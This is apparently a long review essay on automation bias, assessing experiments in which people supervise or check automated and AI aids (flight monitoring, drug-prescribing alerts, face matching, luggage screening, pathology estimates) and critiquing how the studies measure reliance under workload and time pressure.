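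The students judged the defendant more harshly by 0.47 standard deviations when the false evidence was damaging. Some expected to have to justify their judgments on video, but this did not reduce the effect. Those who learned about the video before listening were worse at remembering which statements were true. In the experiments on first impressions, by contrast, accountability had removed the effect of tiredness. With only 23 or 24 students in each group, however, this experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from accountability.

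The judges were also harsher toward the defendant with the damaging false evidence, by 0.34 standard deviations (p = .02). Prison terms averaged 2.3 years for that defendant and 1.18 years for the other. Pantazi and colleagues calculate from this that false damaging evidence would lead to a longer sentence 83% of the time.

That figure is probably too high. The researchers excluded 13 of the judges' responses as outliers, all of them prison terms for the defendant with the false excuses. Only 41 judges gave usable responses, so this removed nearly a third of that defendant's sentences. A prison term can't go below zero, so the excluded terms were probably long. Leaving them out would have widened the gap between the two defendants' sentences and made the judges look more consistent than they were.

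The memory results are better evidence, because they involved no such exclusions. Among the statements they recognized, the judges remembered 25% of the false ones as true and only 5% of the true ones as false. Judges who remembered more false statements as true also tended to be more influenced by the false evidence in their judgments (r = .37). More years on the bench did not measurably help. The judges were about as susceptible as the students, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

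It is also unclear what participants took "false" to mean. The researchers told them the false statements came from reports on other cases, but the statements mentioned the defendant and the victim by name. Pantazi and colleagues admit that this may have made it hard to see the statements as unrelated to the case. A judge who suspected they contained some truth might have chosen to give them some weight.

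### An error in a file summary

The official with the margin note is in much the same position as these judges. She knows the statement about the job is false, but reading it may still change her decision a little, even when she isn't busy. It would be safer for her colleague to delete the sentence before she reads it. Pantazi and colleagues similarly recommend that courts screen evidence before anyone presents it.

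Studies of single statements suggest that people are more likely to keep believing a false statement when the correction gives them nothing to remember in its place. If a summary wrongly says that a claimant can walk fifty metres, a reader who is corrected can remember that he can't, but she has no such replacement if the error is that he visited his sister in March. People find it hardest to reject false statements that sound plausible and concern someone they know nothing about. Most errors in a summary, including a machine-written one, will be of this kind.

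The participants in these experiments knew from a color, a voice or a label which statements were false, so they had no errors to detect. Most errors outside the experiments are unmarked. If an official notices four out of ten errors in the summaries she reads, the experiments apply only to those four. The other six affect her decisions as if they were true, however well she can disregard a statement she knows is false.

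She can't avoid this by doubting everything, either, because checking every sentence against the medical letters could take longer than reading the file without a summary. None of these experiments could show whether a second task or a tight quota would make her check less, because the participants had nothing to check.

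## Supervising automation while doing other work

People who supervise automation have to find its errors themselves, usually while doing other work. For example, a pilot flies the aircraft while a computer monitors the engines. If the computer misses a fault, the pilot may miss it too, which is called an omission error. The experiments on anchors and false statements could not produce this kind of error.

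### One task or three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

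Among people who had other work to do, those supervising automation that behaved consistently caught substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those supervising automation whose behavior changed. When supervision was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's behavior changed. Other work therefore reduced detection mainly when the automation behaved consistently.

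Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. Checking a dependable routine less often can be sensible, as it was for the reviewer with the full queue, but it is harder to justify for participants whose routine was consistently poor. Tiredness can't explain the difference between the groups, since both had worked for the same length of time. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, describe a later experiment in which people increasingly over-relied on an AI's recommendations as they kept using it, even when they used it only briefly each time over a longer period.

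*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance and Reliance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which 30 people controlled simulated drones under low, medium and high workload, with an AI raising alerts on one of their tasks. As workload rose, participants did worse on that task and relied more on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also checked a smaller share of its alerts, although many were false. Alami and colleagues consider some of this reliance appropriate, because handing work to the AI freed people for their other tasks. Still, the drop in checking, which the researchers recorded directly, is the clearest support so far for the usual hypothesis.

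### Where attention goes

The leading explanation is that people move their attention to whatever needs it most. A participant who neglects the tracking task sees the error at once, but neglecting the automated routine has no effect until it misses a malfunction, which she may never notice. She therefore learns to look at the routine less. A routine that keeps changing gives her more reason to keep looking, and a person with no other task has nothing else that needs her attention.

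In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Attention can fail because people don't look at the relevant information or because they look without taking it in. In some experiments, participants opened all the information they needed to reject a wrong recommendation but still followed it.

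Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found that automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and that training or instructions did not prevent it. An office therefore can't assume that experienced staff, an on-screen warning or a second signature will solve the problem.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

The flight simulation kept people busy, but the checking was easy. Prescribing drugs is closer to an official's work, because a doctor may have to read about a drug to tell whether an alert is right. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient.

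The software gave no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and for the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. Within each set, one patient had a long file with eight drugs and two had short files with three drugs each. While the student was reading about drugs for one of the short files, the program interrupted with a dose calculation that required remembering three facts. Students had a drug reference that could settle every case. The researchers warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check.

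| | Short file | Short file, interrupted | Long file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug: no alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the dangerous drug: correct alert | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Missed the dangerous drug: software missed it too | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe drug: no alerts | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Left out a safe drug: false alert | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

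Faulty software produced both kinds of error in large numbers. With short files, students missed the dangerous drug 33 percentage points more often than they did without alerts, and 69% withheld a drug the patient needed because of a false alert. Correct alerts helped even more than missing ones hurt. By these figures, the software would have to miss more than half of the dangerous drugs before students caught fewer of them with it than without it. (This assumes that students would go on trusting such bad software, and it ignores the false alerts.)

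Extra load made no clear difference to students' errors when the software was faulty. They missed the dangerous drug equally often with and without an interruption. They followed false alerts slightly less often when interrupted, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .08). Longer files did not significantly increase either error.

This is weak evidence that load is harmless, though. Even without alerts, students missed about as many dangerous drugs in long files as in short ones, so the long files may not have been hard enough to affect performance. The half-finished prescription stayed on the screen during an interruption, which made it easy to resume. The students also had no time limit and no other patients to care for.

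### Load and effort

In 2018, Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera published a second analysis of the experiment, which tested whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. According to their 2019 paper, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students who missed a dangerous drug had experienced significantly less load than students who caught it, the opposite of what that hypothesis predicts. Load made no difference to whether students obeyed false alerts. The students did find the long files more demanding, so they could tell a heavier task from a lighter one.

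The finding is less strange if some of the load came from checking. A student who reads about three drugs and compares them with the patient's history will find the task more demanding than one who trusts the software. People choose to make this effort, whereas a ringing telephone imposes load on them. A researcher who only asks afterwards how hard people worked can't separate the two kinds of load, and may find that the people who report the most load make the fewest mistakes.

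The 2019 paper, a third analysis of the same data, examined how students checked the drug reference, using a log of which pages each student opened and for how long. Students spent 34% of their time on the reference when they had no software, 27% with faulty software and 18% with correct software. They were also less likely to open the page on the dangerous drug when the software had failed to flag the drug than when they had no software. Students who skipped that page made more errors, as did those who skipped the page on a drug with a false alert.

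The share of time students spent on the reference fell from 34% with short files to 20% with long ones. Students typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds over a short file and 5 minutes 25 seconds over a long one, so they spent roughly 55 seconds reading the reference for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight. That is about 18 seconds per drug with short files and 8 with long ones. The calculation is rough, because the shares come only from cases in which students opened the reference. But it suggests that students spent a roughly fixed amount of time checking, and so less on each drug when there were more to check, even with no deadline.

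Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused the extra errors. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign students to check more or less, and careful students may both read more and notice more. Even among students who opened the page they needed, 46% missed the dangerous drug when the software had failed to flag it, compared with 35% when there were no alerts. About 46% also followed a false alert after opening a page that contradicted it.

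### Too much to do or too hard to check

Many researchers had believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera tested this belief against 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated how hard it was to check the automation in each task. They found that automation bias also occurred when people had a single task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem rather than watch for one and when the automation was hard to check.

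This fits the 1993 experiment. Watching a set of systems is easy with nothing else to do, and people who had only that task caught nearly everything they needed to. Diagnosing a patient can be hard even without other work. Lyell and Coiera still attributed the pattern to cognitive load, reasoning that one difficult task can load a person as much as several easy ones, and they recommended reducing that load. Few of the 40 studies tested statistically whether people made more errors with automation than without it, so we can't tell from the review how much of the pattern comes from load and how much from the effort of checking.

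The best remedy depends on why the official signs bad drafts. If phone calls keep interrupting her, her employer could help by having somebody else answer them. If the problem is that it takes an hour to establish whether a claimant can walk fifty metres, taking away the calls will help only if she then has an hour to spare. Her employer would do better to put the relevant medical evidence beside the draft.

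### Paying to disagree

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort needed to disagree with a suggestion while keeping the rest of the task the same. They recruited 2,784 people online to look at ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and participants had to judge whether it was right. The figures were supposedly extracted by an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong if they disagreed with it, while the others also had to type in the correct one.

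As Beck and colleagues had predicted, people who had to supply a figure made fewer corrections and missed more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = .028). Only the last seven tables counted towards these results. Four of them had wrong figures, so the drop in the share of correct figures rejected must have been larger than the rise in the share of errors missed. After adjusting for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics, the researchers found no difference in accuracy.

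The extra work reduced error detection without making decisions worse. People seem to have demanded more evidence before objecting, and having to type in a figure may have stopped some from objecting on a vague suspicion. In an office, the same reluctance could make it harder for people to get a wrongly drafted refusal overturned. The difference in effort is much larger for an official who can approve a draft with one click but must write a page of reasons to reject it.

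Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, unlike the bonus in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Perhaps the 75 pence bonus was too small or too hard to win. It may also be that people who didn't understand the rules couldn't have done better by trying harder.

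Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong had no lasting effect on trust. This seems at odds with the flight simulation, where steady reliability mattered, but complacency there appeared after about 20 minutes, and the whole set of tables took only about nine on average. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the AI's figures changed people's answers.

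### Images too noisy to judge

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) measured mental workload from brain activity instead of asking participants about it. Participants looked at 240 pictures of everyday things such as boats and dogs, many of them blurred by visual noise. They had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw an AI's answer and chose again. The AI was right 80% of the time on both easy and hard pictures.

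The researchers measured workload with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They divided the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which tends to fall. A clustering program then sorted each person's pictures into low and high workload. The results matched the difficulty the researchers had assigned in advance for 79% of the easy and hard pictures.

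On low-workload pictures, the 34 participants' first answers were about as accurate as the AI's, and their final answers, given after seeing the AI's, were more accurate than either. On high-workload pictures, their first answers were much less accurate than the AI's, and their final answers were still less accurate. Their odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI's was wrong were about a tenth of those on low-workload pictures. They were no more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right, so they were worse at telling when to follow it. Heatmaps showing which part of the picture the AI had used made no significant difference.

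The tenfold drop probably overstates the change. Zhang and colleagues counted switching from a wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer as over-reliance, but excluded cases where the person kept their wrong answer. More first answers are wrong on hard pictures, so people's scores fall even if they are no more willing to switch. For example, someone who follows the AI in half of all disagreements scores 50% if her first answers are all correct when the AI is wrong, but 33% if half of them are wrong. This could explain the whole drop only if, when the AI was wrong, first answers were right a tenth as often on the high-workload pictures, which seems unlikely.

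The experiment also can't separate load from the difficulty of checking. Participants had no second task, and the pictures that made their brains work hardest were mostly the ones they couldn't make out. Looking again at a badly blurred picture may not reveal whether it shows a chair, so a participant has little to set against the AI's answer. To separate the two, researchers would need to give people clear pictures with a distracting second task, and blurred pictures without one. (Shortening the time that people have to look is a different kind of pressure, which experiments on matching faces examine.)

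### Making the check cheaper

Professional pilots whom Zhang and his colleagues interviewed wanted neither to trust an AI blindly nor to have to review every recommendation it made. They worried that a poor system would burden them when they were already busy. Zhang and Reicherts regard this as a problem with recommendations that arrive complete, because the pilot has to work backwards from the answer to check it, which takes longer for more complex decisions.

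One of their experiments tried an alternative for pilots who had to choose another airport to land at. Most of the work in that decision is collecting information from different places, so the system gathered it in a continuously updated table and highlighted possible problems at each airport. Pilots over-relied on the AI less often with these hints than with a recommendation alone, and took about as long to decide. When they had both, they decided faster, because they had already seen most of what they needed to check the recommendation by the time it appeared.

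## Matching faces and screening luggage against the clock

A passport officer can check a computer's verdict on a traveller by comparing the photograph with the face. This takes seconds, but people misjudge 20% to 30% of pairs in standard tests with unfamiliar faces, and experienced professionals can be no better than beginners. Because the check is so quick, an experimenter can control almost exactly how much of it people have time to do.

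### Two seconds with a pair of faces

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Alysha Hua, Peter Hancock and Daniel Carragher (2025) showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 people in the United States, few if any of whom matched faces professionally. Half the pairs showed the same person twice. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered "same" or "different", with no time limit, and said how sure they were. They then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and gave a second answer without seeing the faces again.

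The researchers truthfully told all participants that the system would be right on 92.3% of pairs. The underlying algorithm had judged all 78 pairs correctly, so the researchers made the system give wrong answers on six, two at each viewing time. They chose pairs the algorithm had placed close to the borderline between "same" and "different".

In earlier studies, people took 5 or 6 seconds to compare a pair of faces when they were under no time pressure. The 10-second limit therefore hardly restricted participants, while the 2-second limit gave them less than half the usual time.

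| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answer changed | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Correct first answers lost when the system was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

(The first row follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after people saw the system's answer. The gain was 14.8 points when they had 2 seconds to look and 12.2 points when they had 10, and gains differed significantly across viewing times (p = .007). The system made up for more than half of the accuracy people lost by having less time to look.

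Participants who copied the system every time would have scored 92.3% at every viewing time, but the average participant scored well below that even with 10 seconds. They relied on the system too little, so any extra reliance caused by a deadline would have helped them.

### Weaker first answers

The paper's title says that time pressure increases reliance, and people did change more answers at 2 seconds than at 10 (p = .005). But Hua and colleagues point out that people's first answers were also worse at 2 seconds, so they disagreed with the suggestions more often and had more chances to switch, as happened to the reviewer in the worked example.

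The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much weaker first answers contributed here. If people's errors were independent of the system's, they disagreed with it on about 35% of pairs at 10 seconds and 39% at 2 seconds, and followed it in 42% and 45% of those disagreements. If they had followed it 42% of the time at 2 seconds too, they would have changed 16.5% of their answers. Weaker first answers would therefore account for 1.7 points of the 2.9-point rise in changed answers, or nearly three fifths.

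The independence assumption is not quite right, because the system's errors were on hard pairs. The paper's counts imply that people's first answers were right on only about 45% of those pairs. Allowing for this puts the share between a little under half and about three quarters, depending on how much worse people did on those pairs when they had less time. The rest is a rise of a few percentage points in people's willingness to defer, which may well be noise.

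People deferred to the system most when they were unsure. When the system was right, they changed 30% of the answers they had called guesses, 16% of those they thought probably right and 6.7% of those they were definite about. The figures were similar when the system was wrong, at 33%, 15% and 6.7%. But confidence differed little between viewing times, so it can't explain much of the extra switching.

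People mostly could not tell when to defer to the system. By the same counts, they took its side in about half of the disagreements where it was right and about 40% of those where it was wrong. They had only their memory of two faces to go on, and the system gave no reasons for its answers.

### The errors people let through

Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when the viewing time was 2 seconds, but the result was not significant (p = .290). This is weak evidence against the prediction, because each person saw only two errors at each viewing time.

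The test also compared accuracy losses in percentage points, and people who start with fewer right answers have fewer to lose. The last row of the table accounts for this by showing the loss as a share of the right answers people started with. On that measure, people gave in to a wrong system more often at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, as predicted, but with so few errors, the difference could be due to chance.

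On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy averaged over first and final answers fell as viewing time got shorter (p < .001). People also gave up a larger share of their correct first answers at 2 seconds than at 10, so they must have rejected fewer of the system's errors at 2 seconds. Across all three viewing times, they rejected only a little over a quarter of the errors.

On more than half of these pairs, people had already made the system's mistake themselves, so much of this failure did not come from trusting a computer. A border agency would catch few extra errors by warning its officers against over-trusting the system if they cannot see that the two faces differ. It would catch more by giving them longer to look, or by hiring trained facial examiners, who reliably outperform beginners. But in an earlier experiment examiners, like beginners, were less accurate with 2 seconds to look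 than with 30.

The positive result on accuracy also needs some caution. Hua and colleagues had already run a large preregistered experiment with the same aim and a different set of faces. Its results pointed the same way but were not significant. The researchers think the participants were so accurate on their own that the system had little to add, so they tried again with harder pairs. That explanation is plausible, but the effect was significant in only one of the two experiments, the one where the system was far more accurate than the people using it.

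### Looking for weapons and targets

In the older experiments on this question, people search a picture for something that may not be there. Rice and Keller published the best-known result in 2009, and *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up study, summarizes it.

People who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. In the 2013 follow-up, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

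The improvement also depends on how reliable the aid is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with either a reliable or an unreliable aid. People under time pressure generally depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people from ignoring good automation.

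An experiment with airport X-rays did not reproduce the effect. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 beginners decided whether bags contained a gun or a knife. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second. It then turned gray, and they had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse so that the researchers could record how much of each bag they searched. For half of the 240 bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated "no threat" or "threat item" before the image appeared.

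The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. The aid also reduced it, from 88.3% to 86.3% (p = .012), by about the same amount in both groups. Rieger and colleagues found no sign on any measure that hurried people depended on the aid more, but with just over twenty people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference.

They suggest several reasons why their result differs from Rice and Keller's. The earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid. In their own study, the bags were fairly easy to screen, and people did better without the aid than with it, so it made sense not to rely on it too much. By contrast, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up to Rice and Keller's work, used an aid that was right 95% of the time.

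The argument that people were right to hold back works better for the unhurried group. Rieger and colleagues also calculated how well people could tell bags with weapons from bags without them, regardless of how readily they raised the alarm. The unhurried group scored 2.81, the aid alone 2.59 and the hurried group 1.96. Time pressure made people worse than the aid instead of better, but the hurried group apparently did not respond by relying on it more.

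In each block of 60 bags, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so its "no threat" judgments were right 22 times out of 23. The search records show its effect more clearly. People stopped searching empty bags sooner when they had the aid, which is reasonable given that accuracy. A short time limit also made them stop sooner, but the two effects did not reinforce each other.

Under time pressure, accuracy on bags that contained a weapon fell by 9.4 points. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a late answer as "no threat". Half of the bags contained a weapon, far more than at a real airport. A screener who almost never finds one has much less reason to keep looking after the computer has cleared the bag.

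### One experiment, two descriptions

Papers disagree about what another pair of luggage experiments showed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites them as evidence that people rely less on a system in time-critical situations, and a 2026 paper on pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues repeats this. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites them as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance, and says that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations.

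In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020; in print 2022), participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an unreliable one. The aid gave its advice before participants inspected the bag in the first experiment, and between the inspection and their final decision in the second.

Time pressure worsened people's performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. The advice did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

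In their summary of these results, Rieger and Manzey discuss performance and report neither a rise nor a fall in reliance. Neither can be inferred from the performance figures. Following the reliable aid more under pressure might have improved performance, but the lack of improvement doesn't mean that people followed it less. People can also agree with many wrong recommendations whether they have 9 seconds or 4.5. In the second experiment, where the aid reduced the effect of pressure, people may have disagreed with it more often, as they did with the faces.

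Rieger and Manzey published another paper on time pressure in 2022, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, in which people searched a simulated medical image for target letters. When people worked alone, time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was present, but it did not when they had a highly reliable aid. People also searched less under pressure and when they had the aid. The researchers interpret this as people following the aid without thoroughly checking it.

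This evidence is closer to the usual hypothesis because it records checking directly. But people with less time will search less of an image even if they completely distrust the aid. To show that time pressure makes people rely on the aid, a study would need to find that pressure reduces searching more with the aid than without it. The luggage experiment made that comparison and found no difference.

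Time pressure reduced error detection most clearly in a different task, which Salatino and colleagues describe. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a computer's advice. People detected fewer of the computer's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. As with the face-matching task, they may have trusted the computer more or been worse at working out the right answer.

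### What decides whether pressure helps or hurts

As in the worked example, whether relying more on the aid helps depends largely on how accurate it is compared with the person under the deadline. The face recognition system was far more accurate than the hurried participants, so almost any switch to its answer was likely to help. The beginners who screened luggage were on average slightly more accurate than their aid, so following it more would have gained them little or nothing. Harder targets and faces shift the comparison in the aid's favor, which is why time pressure helped less with easy targets and produced no clear result with the easier set of faces. Skill shifts it toward the person, so expert image readers such as pathologists may have less to gain from deferring than the beginners in these experiments.

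Reliability does not explain all of these results. In Rieger and Manzey's first luggage experiment, even the reliable aid didn't protect people from the effect of time pressure, but in the second, even the unreliable one did. This may be because the advice came before people searched the bag in the first experiment and after they searched it in the second. Someone who hears "no threat" first may search less carefully and so have less evidence of her own to weigh against the aid if it is wrong, whereas someone who has already looked can combine her own judgment with the aid's. The face experiment also gave the advice second, and its aid partly offset the effect of time pressure. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments.

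It also matters what the time limit restricts. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could see the faces, but not how long they could take to answer. At 2 seconds, people had a poor view of the faces but could then think about the system's answer for as long as they liked. Whatever the viewing time, the faces had gone by then, so people couldn't check the answer against them. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a weak first impression, but provides little evidence about whether a deadline stops them from checking.

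A limit on answering could work differently. In the luggage experiment with the mouse, one countdown covered both the search and the decision, so time spent doubting the aid left less time for searching. The drone operators who had 12 seconds to accept or reject advice faced a similar trade-off. Someone in that position might accept the suggestion because it is there, or stick to her first impression because she has no time to reconsider it. An experimenter would have to vary the two kinds of limit separately to find out which is more common.

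The reported target for processing each passenger at passport control is 40 to 70 seconds. Comparing two faces at the usual pace takes only 5 or 6 seconds, so the target doesn't limit officers to a two-second glance. The traveller also stays at the desk, so an officer who disagrees with the system can look again. Whether she does may depend on the length of the queue and what else she has to do in that time.

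Hua and colleagues suggest testing this with one limit for a whole set of faces, such as ten minutes, which people could divide up as they liked. They cite earlier research in which an overall limit did more damage than a strict limit on each pair. An overall limit lets people save time on easy faces and spend it on doubtful ones, but, as for an official with two hundred files waiting, each second look leaves less time for the other faces.

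## Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Most participants in the face-matching and luggage-screening experiments were beginners. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues tested people who do the task for a living. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other pathology staff member, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They each looked at 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of cells in each that were tumor cells.

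Before a genetic test on a tumor, pathologists estimate the percentage of cells in the sample that are tumor cells, because the test works only if the sample contains enough tumor DNA. If they estimate too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Estimating this percentage is hard, partly because it depends on the number of tumor cells, not the area they cover. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two experienced pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. On one slide, their estimates were 90% and 30%.

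Rosbach and colleagues' participants first made estimates for all 20 images without AI help. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure beside each one, and they could switch on colored dots that marked the cells the AI had counted. The figures came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on what is evidently the same experiment, reports that the image and the AI's figure blurred after seven and a half seconds, but that participants could still answer after the time ran out. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test took that long on average.

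### Two measures of reliance

Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always stays between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60% and her final estimate is 48%. She has moved 8 points and is still 12 points from the AI, so her score is 8 ÷ (8 + 12), or 0.4. The ordinary weight of advice would also be 0.4. But if her final estimate is 30%, she has moved 10 points away from the AI and still scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, whereas the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5.

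The researchers also used regression to find the weights on the first estimate and the AI's figure that best predict the final estimates. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the prediction for this pathologist would be 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60, or 48%.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
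| Regression weight on the first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Regression weight on the AI | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Both measures suggest that experts relied more on the AI under the countdown, and the rise in the reliance score was significant (p = .017). This greater reliance did not make their estimates worse overall. With the AI, errors were 1.8 points smaller without the countdown and 3.1 points smaller under it, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .46). The AI's figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234, so moving toward it was right more often than not.

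### Second looks without advice

Both measures treat the expert's first estimate as her own opinion and attribute any later shift toward the AI's figure to the AI. But she gave that estimate two weeks earlier, and pathologists often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Evaluation of the proliferation marker Ki-67 in gliomas*, two pathologists judged the share of dividing cells in 20 brain tumors twice. One chose the same category both times for 13 tumors, and the other for 8. *Calculating the Tumor Nuclei Content for Comprehensive Cancer Panel Testing* (2020) lists the same kind of inconsistency among the problems with tumor-cell estimates.

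Suppose our pathologist ignores the AI completely. She estimates 40% at first and 50% when she looks again, and the AI's figure happens to be 60%. Her reliance score is 0.5. If her second estimate is typically about as far from her first as it is from the AI's figure, her score will average about 0.5 without any influence from the AI. The scores of 0.48 and 0.54 are therefore hard to interpret on their own.

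The regression has a similar problem. The AI's figure and the pathologist's second estimate both depend on the true number of tumor cells, so the AI's figure helps to predict her second estimate even if she ignores it. The noisier her first estimate is, the less it helps to predict the second, and the more weight the regression gives to the AI. The countdown seems to have increased the error in first estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points, which could shift weight to the AI without any change in how much pathologists trusted it.

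A rough calculation shows how large this shift could be. Suppose that, with or without a countdown, she gives the AI's figure a quarter of the weight and her fresh look three quarters. The true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 16. Part of her own error is the same each time she sees an image, with a standard deviation of 12. The rest changes between looks, with a standard deviation of 12 when she is unhurried and 15 when she is hurried. If all these errors are independent, her average errors when working without the AI match those in the table. The regression would then give the AI a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.47 with it, even though she relied on it equally in both cases.

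The reported weights were 0.41 and 0.48. The match shows that noisier estimates could explain most of the rise. It doesn't show that reliance stayed the same, because most of these assumptions are guesses.

The regression weight on the AI was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts may well have noticed when the AI was wrong, perhaps from the colored dots, but noise could also have produced some of the difference. If a first estimate was unusually bad, a second would probably be nearer the truth even without the AI's influence, and so nearer to an accurate AI figure.

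All the experts used the AI in the second round, so the study can't separate the AI's benefit from that of practice. Having some of them do both rounds without the AI would have made this possible, and would also have shown how much their estimates change on a second look.

### How often and how badly

One method of DNA sequencing requires a sample with 25% tumor cells. To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. Pathologists often misjudge whether a sample has enough tumor cells even without AI. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), pathologists wrongly judged that a sample had enough in 27 of 72 observations.

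Experts replaced a correct first answer with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and a wrong first answer with the AI's correct one in 29. By this count they lost more correct answers than they gained, even though their average error fell. This is possible because the count includes only changes that cross the 25% line. If the true figure is 60%, an expert who moves from 30% to 58% is much more accurate, but the change isn't counted because both estimates are above 25%.

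The 7% represents estimates on 20 images from public datasets, although The Pathologist, a trade magazine, published the claim that it represents real patients receiving wrong answers. Some of the estimates would probably have changed even without the AI, since an expert who says 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later.

There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the countdown, but experts may still have given up correct answers more readily under time pressure. The 19 are counted out of all 280 estimates, not just those in which the expert was initially right and the AI wrong. If hurried experts had fewer correct first answers to lose, as their larger errors suggest, they lost a larger share of them.

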